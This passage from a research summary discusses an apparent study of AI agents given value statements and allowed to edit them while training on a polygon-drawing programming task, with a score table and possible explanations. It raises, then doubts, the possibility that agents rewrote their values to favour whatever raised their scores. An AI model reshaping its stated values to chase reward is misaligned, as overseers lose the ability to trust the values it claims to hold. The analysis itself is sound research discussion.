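| Openness to change | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
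| Self-enhancement | 546,739 | 540,794 |
| Self-transcendence | 559,474 | 548,128 |
| No values | 550,220 | 552,375 |

With editing, the gap between the highest and lowest averages shrank from about 60,000 points to 20,000. Agents told to be open scored about 21,700 points above those without values when their statements were fixed, and about 4,900 above with editing. Agents told to be conservative scored about 38,700 below with fixed statements, and about 15,500 below with editing. We would expect this if training pulled the agents back towards what they would do without a statement, although 15 sessions didn't bring the conservative ones all the way back.

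There are other explanations. The agents might have rewritten their statements to favour whatever raised their scores, but that wouldn't explain why the openness agents did worse. Zhang and colleagues found that rewriting can also make an agent less skilled, but that wouldn't explain why the conservation agents did better. In a preliminary reading of the edited statements, Liang and colleagues found that most had become several times longer and very specific to the task. A general preference for bold or proven methods may therefore have got lost among instructions for drawing better polygons.

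We can't tell from a score on a programming problem whether a value has weakened or the agent has buried it under technical advice. Testing the agents on a problem where advice about polygons is useless would help separate the two, but Liang and colleagues didn't test the edited statements on other tasks.
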